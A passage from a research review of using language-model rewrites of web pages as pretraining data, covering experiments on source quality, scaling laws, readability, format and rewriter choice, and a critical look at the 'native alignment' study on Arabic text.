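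However, switching off rewriting meant deleting those pages instead of training on their original text. The experiment therefore shows that rewriting these pages is better than discarding them, but not how much of the benefit came from the new wording and how much from keeping the pages at all. The alternatives in the table also don't include a strong quality classifier like the one REWIRE was compared with.

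### Poor sources or good ones?

REWIRE and ReScraper both send poor pages to a rewriter. Researchers disagree about whether that is where rewriting helps most.

Pieler, Bellagente and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels*, repeated the WRAP experiment on several corpora. They used a seven-billion-parameter model to rewrite each corpus as questions and answers, then trained 1.6-billion-parameter models for 100 billion tokens on either the original text or an equal mix of original and rewritten text. After looking through samples, they ranked CulturaX, a multilingual web corpus, below C4 in quality, and C4 below FineWeb-Edu.

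| Corpus | Originals | Originals and rewrites | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX, English | 56.4 | 58.0 | +1.6 |
| C4 | 57.6 | 59.3 | +1.7 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 60.4 | 60.3 | −0.1 |
| CulturaX, German | 36.8 | 40.5 | +3.7 |
| CulturaX, Spanish | 33.6 | 36.7 | +3.1 |
| CulturaX, Italian | 32.2 | 35.6 | +3.4 |

The English scores average seven tasks and the non-English scores average three, so they aren't directly comparable. Within English, rewriting helped the two weaker corpora but not the strongest. Unrewritten FineWeb-Edu also scored higher than rewritten C4. Pieler and colleagues conclude that their method benefits only low- to medium-quality text.

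Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*. They used two 10-billion-token sets of Portuguese web documents. Documents in one set scored above 2.5 out of 5 for educational or scientific value, and those in the other scored from 0.5 to 2. A seven-billion-parameter model rewrote both sets in WRAP's four styles, producing about 30 billion tokens from each. They then continued pretraining two existing, mainly English models on either the originals alone or the originals with the rewrites.

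Almeida and colleagues compared the effects of rewriting good and poor documents, running each condition only once. With a seven-billion-parameter model, rewriting the good documents raised the score on 44 Portuguese tasks by 3.4 points out of 100, compared with 0.5 for rewriting the poor ones. At each model's best checkpoint, the gains were 2.5 and 0.6. Choosing better sources helped more than rewriting worse ones, since the model trained on good documents alone scored 38.5 and the one trained on poor documents with their rewrites scored 35.8. The pattern disappeared with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, where poor documents without rewriting tied for the best score.

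Nemotron-CC includes rewrites of both low-quality and high-quality documents, made in different ways. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a model paraphrased lower-quality documents in the style of Wikipedia, and for high-quality documents it wrote questions and answers or extracted the knowledge into forms such as textbook passages. Nguyen and colleagues tested these released datasets as alternatives to REWIRE's rewrites, and neither kind of source did better at both scales. At 1B, the extracted knowledge scored 0.295 and the paraphrases of lower-quality documents scored 0.285, against a baseline of 0.289. At 3B, the extracted knowledge scored 0.364 and the better of two mixes with the paraphrases scored 0.368, against a baseline of 0.362.

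#### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because Nguyen and colleagues discarded 90% of the rewrites before training, while Almeida and colleagues kept them all. A document's quality score before REWIRE rewrote it was only weakly correlated with its score afterwards (0.18). If rewriting turns only some poor documents into good training text, a filter can remove the failures that a model would otherwise be trained on.

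The experiments also differ in the text they combine with the rewrites. REWIRE adds rewrites of mostly poor documents to filtered originals, which tests whether salvaged text can extend a good corpus. The Portuguese experiment combined rewrites of poor documents with those same documents, which tested whether paraphrasing can repair a bad corpus. Paraphrasing by a seven-billion-parameter model in WRAP's styles did little to repair it. A faithful paraphrase of a page that contains little information will also contain little, whereas REWIRE's rewriter could add information from its own knowledge.

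Repetition also affects the results. Pieler and colleagues had enough English text to train for 100 billion tokens with almost no repeats, even in FineWeb-Edu. In the Portuguese experiment, models without rewrites trained repeatedly on the same 10 billion tokens, while models with rewrites had about 40 billion distinct tokens. Part of the 3.4-point gain on good documents therefore comes from less repetition. Almeida and colleagues point out that rewriting poor documents reduced repetition just as much but produced a much smaller gain, so the number of distinct tokens can't be the whole explanation. But a new version of a useful page may help a model more than a new version of a useless one, even if the rewriter improves neither.

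None of this explains the large gains in German, where Pieler and colleagues had 96 billion tokens of original text and barely needed to repeat any. They suggest that CulturaX is especially low-quality outside English.

In the Portuguese experiments, rewriting raised the seven-billion-parameter model's score on the benchmark's ethics tasks from 40.0 to 45.1 with good sources and from 31.6 to 37.3 with poor ones, even though the four rewriting styles had nothing to do with ethics. These were single runs, and a score on ethics tasks doesn't show how a model would behave, but a comparison with value-neutral rewrites would reveal gains like these. On general knowledge, rewriting the good documents lowered the score from 48.2 to 44.8, possibly because the rewriter distorted some facts.

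### How the answer changes with scale and scarce data

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) studied two things that a single comparison can't show: how much rewritten text to use, and whether the answer would hold for a larger model. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. They used a seven-billion-parameter model to rewrite web pages in clear, Wikipedia-like prose or as questions and answers. They then measured the trained models' loss, which is lower when a model predicts held-out text better.

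Kang and colleagues found that training on rewrites alone was no faster than training on the originals. With one-third rewrites and two-thirds originals, models reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at the larger token budgets, and the best share of rewrites settled near 30%. The originals were unfiltered Common Crawl, though, so good filtering might have produced some of the same speed-up. When the researchers extrapolated their results, a mix with two-thirds rewrites did marginally better than one with a third at larger token budgets, but marginally worse at larger model sizes.

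Kang and colleagues' speed-up doesn't count the compute that produced the rewrites. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, included it. They fitted this equation to the results of several hundred training runs:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

N is the number of model parameters, D is the number of training tokens, R is the share of those tokens that are rewrites, and T is the number of distinct natural tokens available. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, as in ordinary scaling laws.

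E(R) is the floor, the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data:

E(R) = E₀ − λₙ ln(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ ln(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

The first logarithm measures the harm from removing natural text, and the second measures the benefit of adding rewrites. λₙ is the share of the test text that natural text covers better than rewrites do, and ρₙ is how well rewrites cover that part relative to natural text. λₛ and ρₛ are the equivalent quantities for the part that rewrites cover better.

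F is a penalty for repeating natural text:

F = P(1 − R)^s × ((1 − R)D/T − 1)

The fraction (1 − R)D/T is the number of passes over the natural text. With one pass or fewer, the penalty is zero.

Total compute is 6ND for training plus 4MRD for rewriting, where M is the number of parameters in the rewriter. A rewritten token therefore takes compute both to produce and to train on.

#### When natural text is plentiful

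Roberts and colleagues first mixed FineWeb-Edu with the existing FinePhrase rewrites. The best share of rewrites rose from under 10% with 3 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations of training compute to 32% with 10²².

The compute needed for rewriting explains the rise. At the smaller budget, the best model under the fitted law has about 290 million parameters and trains on 1.7 billion tokens. Producing 32% of those tokens with a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter would take more compute than the entire budget. At the larger budget, the best model has 22 billion parameters and trains on about 75 billion tokens, and producing 32% of them takes less than 2% of the compute.

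Roberts and colleagues fitted the law to smaller runs, then trained the 22-billion-parameter model to test it. The law predicted the model's loss to within 1.1%. Training on 32% rewrites gave a loss of 0.983 bits per byte of text, compared with 1.061 without rewrites. The model trained on rewrites also predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of 16 test sources, so a rewriter's ability doesn't limit the models trained on its output.

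However, the gain varied across sources. About a third of the average gain came from a single source of program code, which FineWeb-Edu covers poorly, so adding real code to the corpus might have achieved part of the same gain. On ordinary English web text from C4, rewrites made almost no difference (0.828 against 0.827).

#### When natural text is scarce

In the other setting, Roberts and colleagues limited the natural data to 5 billion tokens. The rewriter was the same size as the model being trained and had learned from the same 5 billion tokens, plus a small set of example rewrites from a stronger model, so it could add little outside knowledge.

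Their fitted values for a 3-billion-parameter model make it possible to work through two cases. They are E₀ = 1.040, λₙ = 0.0823, ρₙ = 0.0872, λₛ = 0.0041, ρₛ = 0.0001, B = 444,000, β = 0.647, P = 0.0174 and s = 2.082. The model's size is fixed, so E₀ already includes the term for N. With 71% rewrites, for example, the floor is

1.040 − 0.0823 × ln(1 − 0.9128 × 0.71) − 0.0041 × ln(0.71) ≈ 1.13.

The small compute budget below is enough for 3 passes over the natural text, and the large one is enough for 24. Rewriting uses part of the compute, so the models with rewrites train on fewer tokens.

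| | Small budget, no rewrites | Small budget, 71% rewrites | Large budget, no rewrites | Large budget, 71% rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 15B | 10B | 120B | 81B |
| Passes over natural text | 3 | 0.6 | 24 | 4.7 |
| Floor | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| Data term, B/D^β | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Repetition penalty | 0.03 | 0 | 0.40 | Under 0.01 |
| Predicted loss | 1.23 | 1.28 | 1.51 | 1.17 |

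With the small budget, this much rewriting is not worthwhile, because it raises the floor and leaves the model with less data, and there is little repetition to prevent. With the large budget, it avoids a repetition penalty of 0.40 and adds only about 0.06 through the other terms. The best share of rewritten data that Roberts and colleagues observed for this model rose from 13% at the small budget to 71% at the large one.

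The 0.34 gap in loss at the large budget exaggerates the benefit of rewriting, because training without rewrites could stop before completing 24 passes over the same text. The model without rewrites reached its lowest loss, 1.24, partway through training and then began to overfit. Rewriting improves on that loss by about 0.07.

The results also depend on the test. Roberts and colleagues measured how well the models predicted the correct answers to questions from ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU. For the 3-billion-parameter model, no tested share of rewrites beat natural text alone until the budget exceeded 6 passes. For a 550-million-parameter model, natural text alone was best at seven of the eight budgets. On mathematics and code, some rewriting helped at every budget and model size.

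## Do readability, format or added content explain the capability gains?

A rewritten web page is usually easier to read than the original, and it may also have a more useful format or contain facts that the original lacks. Any of these could explain why models do better when developers add rewrites to a corpus. In experiments so far, readability has made little difference and format has made a clear one, although much of the effect of format comes from a single reading-comprehension test. Added content is harder to rule out, because none of the experiments below removed it while leaving the rest of the rewrite unchanged.

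### Readability

Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, changed how hard a text was to read while keeping its content roughly the same. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite 2 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, using shorter sentences and more common words. They gave the model one paragraph at a time because it tended to summarise longer passages. If a paragraph was unsuitable or its rewrite was much too long or too short, they dropped it from both the original and simplified text.

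The simplified version had 1.71 billion tokens and about half as many different words as the original. Most simplified texts stayed close in meaning to their originals, but some details disappeared. In one printed example, the original describes the writer sitting in an office and feeling bad, but the simplified version leaves out the office.

Velasco and Roque then trained models from scratch on either the original or the simplified text. They fine-tuned each model on seven language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another, and also tested the models on other tasks without fine-tuning. Each cell gives the score with original text, then with simplified text.

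| Model size | Seven fine-tuned tasks | Grammar (BLiMP supplement) | World knowledge (EWoK) | School science (ARC-Easy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28M | 67.4 / 67.1 | 55.9 / 57.5 | 52.8 / 52.7 | 33.3 / 31.9 |
| 58M | 67.9 / 68.3 | 59.0 / 62.2 | 52.7 / 53.8 | 39.1 / 33.6 |
| 79M | 68.9 / 68.8 | 60.5 / 61.6 | 54.1 / 53.1 | 38.8 / 38.1 |
| 124M | 68.9 / 69.7 | 62.6 / 63.3 | 54.1 / 54.0 | 38.1 / 38.9 |
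| 256M | 69.8 / 70.3 | 62.6 / 63.7 | 56.2 / 55.1 | 42.1 / 38.8 |
| 500M | 71.2 / 70.8 | 61.9 / 63.8 | 56.7 / 54.9 | 41.0 / 34.0 |

After fine-tuning, the scores of models pretrained on simplified and original text never differed by more than 0.8 points. Pretraining does affect performance on these tasks, since models with no pretraining scored only 61 to 63. Without fine-tuning, models pretrained on simplified text did better on grammar at every model size, while those pretrained on original text usually did better on world knowledge and school science. Velasco and Roque pretrained each model only once, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

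This experiment found that simplifying decent prose doesn't make it better training data. Its source, FineWeb-Edu, is already filtered and had little of the noise found in a raw crawl, so the experiment didn't test the repair of noisy text. Rewriting a broken page might still help by making it intelligible.

In a second experiment with the same two corpora, *Beyond Repetition* (Roque and Velasco, 2025) compared training twice on the original text with training once on the original and once on the simplified version, mixed together. Mixing in the simplified version raised a 256-million-parameter model's average on five fine-tuned tasks from 73.9 to 75.7, but a 124-million-parameter model gained only 0.2 points. Simplified text alone had been about as good as the original, so the larger model probably benefited from seeing a second wording, whether or not it was easier to read. The experiment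 didn't include a paraphrase as difficult as the original, so it can't confirm this.

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Readability ≠ Learnability*, tested the effect of readability with much smaller models and entirely synthetic text. Earlier work had found that very small models could learn to write coherent stories from TinyStories, a collection of generated children's stories, and many people credited its childlike language. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick had Llama 3.1 write a billion tokens of children's stories and a billion tokens of stories for college-educated readers, which had to include words such as "verisimilitude" and "itinerant". Models with 262,000 to 33 million parameters learned to write about equally coherently from either set, but coherence developed faster with the adult stories.

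Models of the same sizes performed poorly when trained on ordinary web text. Both sets of stories also came from prompts with a fixed template, so they reused many of the same short word sequences. The number of distinct sequences was a better predictor than readability of how well the models learned.

### Format

The study behind FinePhrase is the widest comparison of formats. Niklaus and colleagues had a language model rewrite web pages using a dozen instructions, then trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model for each set of rewrites. Each model trained on 21 billion tokens, half rewrites and half original pages. Unless stated otherwise, the rewriter was the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, and both halves came from FineWeb-HQ, the FineWeb pages that scored 4 or 5 for educational value.

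Eight of the instructions came from Nemotron-CC, REWIRE and *BeyondWeb*, a study discussed below. Niklaus and colleagues wrote the other four, which were for rewriting a document as a mathematical word problem with a worked solution, a table followed by a question about it, a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ), or a step-by-step tutorial. As a FAQ, the forum post about copper pipe might include the question "Can copper be joined directly to galvanised steel?" and the answer "No."

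The table gives scores on four of the 12 tests and the average over all 12, which are grouped into six equally weighted categories. SQuAD v2 tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. The first two rows are for models trained only on original text. DCLM, another filtered web corpus, had the highest average of the eight existing datasets that Niklaus and colleagues tried.

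| Training data | Average | SQuAD v2 | ARC | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-HQ only | 11.82 | 34.54 | 17.31 | 7.51 | 5.73 |
| DCLM only | 13.77 | 42.56 | 15.26 | 9.25 | 7.42 |
| Extracted knowledge | 11.81 | 34.45 | 17.52 | 6.97 | 5.60 |
| Summary | 13.01 | 39.55 | 19.51 | 7.18 | 5.57 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrase | 13.14 | 42.90 | 19.46 | 7.40 | 5.90 |
| REWIRE's prompt | 13.72 | 44.95 | 19.63 | 7.44 | 5.69 |
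| Continuation of the page | 13.73 | 43.27 | 20.49 | 7.52 | 6.08 |
| Tutorial | 14.30 | 45.49 | 21.34 | 7.71 | 6.07 |
| FAQ | 14.45 | 50.20 | 21.57 | 7.70 | 6.09 |
| Question-answer pairs | 14.58 | 51.65 | 21.56 | 7.51 | 5.86 |
| Table and question | 14.83 | 47.37 | 22.76 | 7.38 | 5.94 |
| Maths problem | 15.31 | 53.81 | 20.73 | 7.68 | 6.11 |

The five formats at the bottom beat DCLM, while paraphrases and summaries did not. The rewriter, the source and the original text mixed in were the same throughout, so the differences come from the instruction. This is good evidence that format matters, but an instruction can also add content. A maths problem, for example, needs a solution that the page probably didn't contain.

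#### How much comes from one reading test

SQuAD v2 makes up one-twelfth of the average, and its scores rose so much that it accounts for a large part of the gains over DCLM:

| Format | Gain over DCLM | Part from SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | 1.54 | 0.94 |
| Table and question | 1.06 | 0.40 |
| Question-answer pairs | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| FAQ | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Tutorial | 0.53 | 0.24 |

Almost all the advantage of question-answer pairs and FAQs over DCLM came from SQuAD v2. More of the advantage of tables and tutorials came from other tests, especially ARC.

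Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing general data quality with "benchmark-format alignment", in which training text resembles the tests. Kang and colleagues likewise relate question-and-answer rewriting to adding instruction-following data early in training. A document made of questions and short answers gives the model practice for tests in the same format. This practice may well be useful, since people ask chatbots questions about documents. But a higher average score then partly reflects improvement at this one task, rather than more learning from the web.

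Leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation for the gains. Niklaus and colleagues searched for documents that shared ten consecutive tokens or words with any test item. They found 735 such documents per billion tokens in their rewrites, compared with 841 in the source. This search would not detect text that has the same form as the tests but different wording.

*BeyondWeb* (2025), a study by the data company Datology AI, tested the effect of format without using a rewriter. It increased the share of web text that was already conversational, such as FAQ pages, question forums, customer support and audio transcripts. This text made up 3.67% of the original corpus, RedPajama. Raising its share to 20% raised average accuracy from 43.2% to 44.0%, and raising it to 50% brought accuracy to only 44.1%. By comparison, rewriting produced gains of several points in the company's other experiments.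 However, audio transcripts resemble the tests much less than generated question-answer pairs do, so text in a format closer to the tests might have had a larger effect.

#### Why the baseline matters

Every rewriting format scored below DCLM on the common-sense tests HellaSwag and PIQA. Most of the gap came from the choice of source pages, since untouched FineWeb-HQ also scored low on both and rewriting it left its scores roughly unchanged. Even FineWeb's least educational pages scored higher than FineWeb-HQ on the two tests, at 8.95 and 6.30.

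Rewriting did reduce these scores when it replaced the original text completely. With the four formats that Niklaus and colleagues wrote themselves, HellaSwag scores fell to between 6.05 and 6.99 when the training data included no original pages, although training on the maths problems alone still gave an average of 15.20 across all the tests. Datology AI also found a small loss in an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with training on the text that was rewritten. Replacing 40% of the RedPajama text with question-answer rewrites raised accuracy from 47.7% to 54.5% on RACE-M, a reading test for middle-school pupils, but lowered it from 65.7% to 64.3% on HellaSwag and from 76.3% to 75.5% on PIQA.

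Whether paraphrasing appears to help also depends on the baseline. Wikipedia-style paraphrases of FineWeb-HQ scored 1.32 points above FineWeb-HQ itself and 0.63 points below DCLM. Paraphrasing therefore improved those pages, but a developer with access to DCLM would have done better to train on it unchanged.

Niklaus and colleagues also rewrote other corpora as tutorials. These included FineWeb-LQ, made of pages with educational scores of 0 or 1, and Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, stories and blog posts that a language model wrote from a list of topics.

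| Source of the tutorials | Source only, no rewrites | Tutorials mixed with their source | Tutorials mixed with FineWeb-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-HQ | 11.82 | 14.30 | 14.30 |
| DCLM | 13.77 | 13.69 | 14.77 |
| Cosmopedia | 10.33 | 10.36 | 13.88 |
| FineWeb-LQ | 8.83 | 9.63 | 12.99 |

Rewriting text as tutorials raised the FineWeb-HQ score by 2.48 points but did not raise the DCLM score when the other half of the text was also DCLM. A format that helps one corpus may therefore not help another. The highest score came from mixing DCLM tutorials with FineWeb-HQ, but Niklaus and colleagues report no model trained on both corpora without rewriting, so some of that gain could come from combining two different kinds of web text.

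In the last column, as in the REWIRE experiments, rewriting poor pages helped when the rest of the mix was good originals. Tutorials from FineWeb-LQ mixed with FineWeb-HQ scored 12.99, compared with 11.82 for FineWeb-HQ alone. For FAQs, the quality of the source made almost no difference. Those made from the least educational pages scored 14.39, and those from the most educational pages scored 14.45. Datology AI also found that source quality had a small effect. Good originals mixed with rewrites of good pages gave 49.2% accuracy, compared with 48.6% when mixed with rewrites of ordinary pages and 45.6% when the ordinary pages were not rewritten.

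#### How reliable the scores are

To check the effect of chance, Niklaus and colleagues trained 72 models, varying their starting weights and the order of their data. They compared FineWeb-HQ alone with an equal mix of FineWeb-HQ and tables written by SmolLM2. The tables raised the average score by 4.7 to 5.2 points at all four model sizes, while the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.5. That gain is too large to be due to chance, but a difference of a few tenths of a point between two formats could be, and most of the other comparisons relied on single runs.

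FineWeb-HQ is a weak baseline on these tests. In the same runs, a 6.2-billion-parameter model trained on it alone averaged 13.38, less than the 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM.

Scores also depended somewhat on the share of rewrites. With SmolLM2 as the rewriter, the average score over the four new formats rose from 15.1 with 10% rewrites to 16.4 with 50%, then stayed between 16.7 and 16.8 from 60% to 90%. The best share was higher than the 30% that Kang and colleagues found, perhaps because these tests measure question answering rather than prediction of held-out text.

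### Content that the rewriter adds

If the rewriter's knowledge caused the gains, a larger rewriter should produce better training data because it has more knowledge. Niklaus and colleagues tested this by using five sizes of Gemma 3 to write maths problems. The last column below recalculates their average without SQuAD v2, which leaves DROP as the only test in the reading category. GSM8K is a set of school-level maths problems.

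| Rewriter size | Average | SQuAD v2 | GSM8K | Average without SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 13.80 | 44.42 | 10.60 | 11.65 |
| 1B | 15.31 | 53.81 | 12.36 | 12.17 |
| 4B | 15.06 | 46.03 | 13.51 | 12.83 |
| 12B | 14.68 | 43.39 | 13.96 | 12.51 |
| 27B | 14.76 | 42.08 | 14.30 | 12.68 |

Rewriters with more than 1 billion parameters did not improve the average score across all tests. But this result depends on SQuAD v2, where the 1-billion-parameter rewriter did unusually well. Without that test, all three larger rewriters beat it by 0.3 to 0.7 points. Some of that difference could be chance, but the GSM8K score rose with every increase in rewriter size. Larger rewriters probably write correct solutions more often, which would be a benefit from added content.

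The rewriter's knowledge may also explain some of the gains in other results. When the rewriter continued a page, supplying all the new content itself, moving from 1 billion to 12 billion parameters raised the average from 13.73 to 14.79. For summaries, where the source supplies the content, the same change lowered it from 13.02 to 11.54. But the larger model did not help with continuations of low-quality pages. With REWIRE's more demanding prompt, the average rose from 13.73 with 1 billion parameters to 14.58 with 4 billion, but larger rewriters brought no further improvement. Datology AI found that accuracy rose from 47.3% with a 1-billion-parameter Llama rewriter to 48.8% with 3 billion and 49.2% with 8 billion.

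#### The choice of rewriter

Rewriters of about the same size gave quite different results. Averaged over the four new formats, the scores ranged from 14.49 with Qwen 3 to 16.55 with SmolLM2, although both models have 1.7 billion parameters. More than half of that gap came from SQuAD v2. Pieler and colleagues had also found larger differences between model families than between model sizes.

SmolLM2's advantage is unlikely to come from better knowledge. In 10,000 attempts at writing maths problems, only 57% of its equations were correct, compared with 79% of Qwen 3's. 23% of SmolLM2's outputs contained no digits. Given a page about the architect Paul Revere Williams, it wrote a question asking who he was instead of a maths problem. Niklaus and colleagues suggest that SmolLM2 rewrites well because its developers trained it specifically on rewriting tasks.

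Datology AI saw less variation, perhaps because it compared larger rewriters, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Rewrites from four model families gave accuracies between 48.9% and 49.9%. The best data came from OLMo 2, which had the lowest benchmark accuracy of the four, so general ability is a poor guide to choosing a rewriter. Changing the rewriter can shift scores by more than changing the format, so a test of native alignment needs to use the same rewriter for both sets of rewrites.

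#### Summaries and text generated from scratch

Datology AI also compared rewriting with generating new text. It trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens, half of them web text. The other half was either the same web text repeated, summaries of it written by an 8-billion-parameter model, or Cosmopedia, a dataset written by a much larger model.

| Second half of the training text | Accuracy |
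|---|---|
| The same web text again | 45.5% |
| Summaries | 46.7% |
| Cosmopedia | 47.1% |
| *BeyondWeb* rewrites | 50.4% |

A chart in the same study gives 46.8% for both summaries and Cosmopedia. Either way, summaries captured most of Cosmopedia's gain, although the prompt was only for a summary, which made added facts unlikely. Datology AI attributes the summaries' gain to their having more information per token. But similar scores don't prove a common cause, since summaries could help by condensing familiar facts while Cosmopedia helps by supplying new ones.

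In another comparison, a model wrote continuations of web passages. Training with these continuations gave 46.2% accuracy, the same as adding 10 billion tokens of new web text. Datology AI notes that the model could have added knowledge of its own, so this experiment can't separate the effect of added facts from the effect of new wording.

The full *BeyondWeb* method combines changes in format, style and structure, and its data isn't public. The largest models, which had 8 billion parameters, reached 63.7% accuracy with *BeyondWeb*, compared with 58.4% with question-answer rewrites and 56.6% with RedPajama alone. The comparison favours *BeyondWeb* because its rewrites came from selected high-quality DCLM pages, while the question-answer rewrites came from RedPajama, which is lightly filtered. Datology AI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

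### Why uniform rewrites teach less

When a rewriter follows the same template for every page, much of its output becomes predictable. Of 10,000 maths problems written by Qwen 3, 7,619 began with "Problem:". Judged by the first ten characters, Qwen 3 produced only 40 different openings, while SmolLM2 produced 1,897. Niklaus and colleagues call this repetitiveness "template collapse" and think it explains why Qwen 3's tidier output made worse training data.

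Models learn from their prediction errors. Once a model has learned that documents always start with "Problem:" and later move to "Solution:", it predicts those words almost perfectly and learns very little from them, but they still take up part of the token budget. A single template also gives the model fewer examples of the different ways people might express the same facts.

The evidence that variety improves scores is less clear than the contrast between SmolLM2 and Qwen 3 suggests. Of the six models, Falcon 3 gave the second-best training data with only 476 different openings, while Gemma 3 produced 1,857 and came fifth. More generally, Niklaus and colleagues found only a weak negative correlation (−0.29) between consistent formatting and the trained models' scores.

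The story experiments need not contradict this, although Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick found that repetitive text was easier to learn. Their models wrote coherently only when the prompt resembled the training stories. Uniform text can be easy to learn because it contains fewer patterns, but a general-purpose model has to learn the missing patterns too.

Variety may matter more in longer training. Datology AI trained 1-billion-parameter models for a trillion tokens. In the comparison datasets, 40% of those tokens were synthetic. The benefit of question-answer rewrites levelled off, while the more varied *BeyondWeb* rewrites kept improving the model relative to one trained on RedPajama. Cosmopedia, whose textbook style is more uniform, also did worse than *BeyondWeb*. But it contains only about 27 billion tokens, so the model must have seen it about 15 times, and this repetition could explain its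 lower score as much as the uniform style.

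## What did the native alignment study show?

Liang, Cai and colleagues (2024) coined the term "native alignment" in *Alignment at Pre-training! Towards Native Alignment for Arabic LLMs*. They had a language model rewrite 10 billion tokens of Arabic web text, continued pretraining Llama 3 models on the result, and reported that the models became safer and more helpful. But the rewrites also repaired grammar and removed advertisements and junk, and none of the experiments separates the effect of this cleaning from that of changed values.

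The study's definition of alignment adds to the difficulty because it covers the accuracy, fluency and safety of a model's answers. A model that merely writes better Arabic therefore counts as better aligned, and the results could support native alignment in this sense even if the model's values had not changed.

The argument for native alignment starts from the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later alignment only teaches it which style and format to use with people. Liang and colleagues infer that changing the much larger body of pretraining text would align a model more deeply and leave less work for post-training. However, every model they trained had already been pretrained on unrewritten text, so they tested whether rewritten text can change a model late in training, but not whether a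 model that had never seen the originals would turn out better. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) later trained models from scratch, but varied only the text about AI systems.

### The pipeline

The rewriting had four steps:

1. Remove duplicate documents from the web data.
2. Have GPT-4, in the role of "alignment expert", rewrite 10,000 randomly chosen samples according to a written code of conduct.
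3. Fine-tune a much smaller model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen1.5-4B-Chat, on these pairs of original and rewritten text.
4. Use the small model to rewrite 10 billion tokens from ArabicText 2022, a public Arabic corpus.

The small model learned from GPT-4's edits, so GPT-4's judgement of what is offensive or unfair largely determined which values went into the data. Rewriting reduced 10 billion tokens of source text to about 8.6 billion.

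#### How faithful were the rewrites?

Liang and colleagues checked for hallucinations (invented content) by reviewing 90 pairs of original and rewritten text by hand. They describe the rate as acceptable but do not give it. Even if they had found no hallucinations in the 90 pairs, the true rate could still have been about 3%. They list hallucination as an unsolved limitation.

In a side experiment, Liang and colleagues trained several rewriters from Llama 3 8B, each on 1,000 of GPT-4's example rewrites. They trained one on rewrites that had greatly lowered the text's perplexity, a sign of heavy changes, and another on rewrites that had barely affected it. They then had GPT-4 grade the rewriters' output from 1 to 10.

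| Examples used for training | Format | Accuracy of information | Content moderation | Advertisement removal | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fall in perplexity | 6.58 | 5.07 | 6.73 | 8.08 | 5.38 |
| Little change in perplexity | 7.51 | 6.82 | 7.62 | 8.65 | 6.83 |
| Random (average of three) | 7.27 | 6.27 | 7.47 | 8.57 | 6.55 |

Accuracy was the weakest grade in every row. The rewriter that learned from heavy changes did worst on everything, including content moderation, so heavier rewriting did not make the text safer here. The actual rewriter was a smaller model with ten times as many examples, so its grades might have been different.

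### The code of conduct and the prompt

Liang and colleagues describe a code of conduct with four concerns: format, values, content moderation and the preservation of knowledge. The GPT-4 prompt in their paper has six criteria, only one of which concerns values.

| Stated concern | What the printed prompt asks for |
|---|---|
| Format: repair layout, punctuation and grammar | Correct grammar; remove advertisements, links and garbled characters; keep language and style consistent; standardise formulas; standardise code |
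| Values: keep values fair and avoid controversy | Nothing specific |
| Moderation: prohibit hate and violence, respect religious taboos | Exclude content that is illegal or culturally offensive in Arabic contexts |
| Knowledge: preserve as much as possible | Nothing specific, except to leave text without errors unchanged |

Under the one criterion about values, the model must "identify and exclude" offensive content, which is closer to deletion than to rewriting. The prompt also lets the model discard a passage if it is junk or too difficult to rewrite. In the prompt's worked example, the model judges the content appropriate and makes only small language corrections.

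A diagram of the pipeline lists further instructions, such as avoiding taking sides on controversial issues, correcting statements that involve religious taboos, and changing only what is clearly inappropriate. Liang and colleagues also say the printed prompt emphasises fairness, religious taboos and knowledge preservation, but none of these appear in it. The prompt is headed "Revised Prompt", so there was probably more than one version, and they do not specify which one produced the data.

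The rewriting changed attitudes in some documents. Liang and colleagues print four before-and-after examples. One loses its web code, another loses a shopping link, and the edits to the other two rewrite values. In one of these, the original tells women not to complain about cleaning the house and men to always take the rubbish out. The rewrite replaces "woman" with "individual" and "man" with "person", which removes the gender roles but leaves two odd rules for everybody. In the other, the writer threatens to beat someone for breaking a Lego set, and in the rewrite the writer is "really upset" instead. The study does not report what share of the 10 billion tokens received value edits like these and what share was only cleaned.

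A rewriter following the printed prompt would correct the spelling in the forum post about copper pipe and remove the PipePro advertisement. It would remove the remark about immigrants only if it classified the remark as illegal or offensive in Arabic contexts.

### What changed in the text

Before training any models, Liang and colleagues measured the pipeline's effect on 8,000 Arabic samples using OpenAI's moderation classifier, which scores text between 0 and 1 for several kinds of harm.

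| | Harassment | Hate | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0293 | 0.0067 | 0.0022 | 0.0127 |
| Rewritten | 0.0232 | 0.0049 | 0.0015 | 0.0106 |
| Change | −21% | −27% | −32% | −17% |

The scores fell substantially in relative terms, but they were low to begin with, and the largest absolute fall was 0.006. About three-quarters of the average score remained in most categories. The averages also don't show whether a few very offensive passages became harmless or many ordinary passages scored slightly lower.

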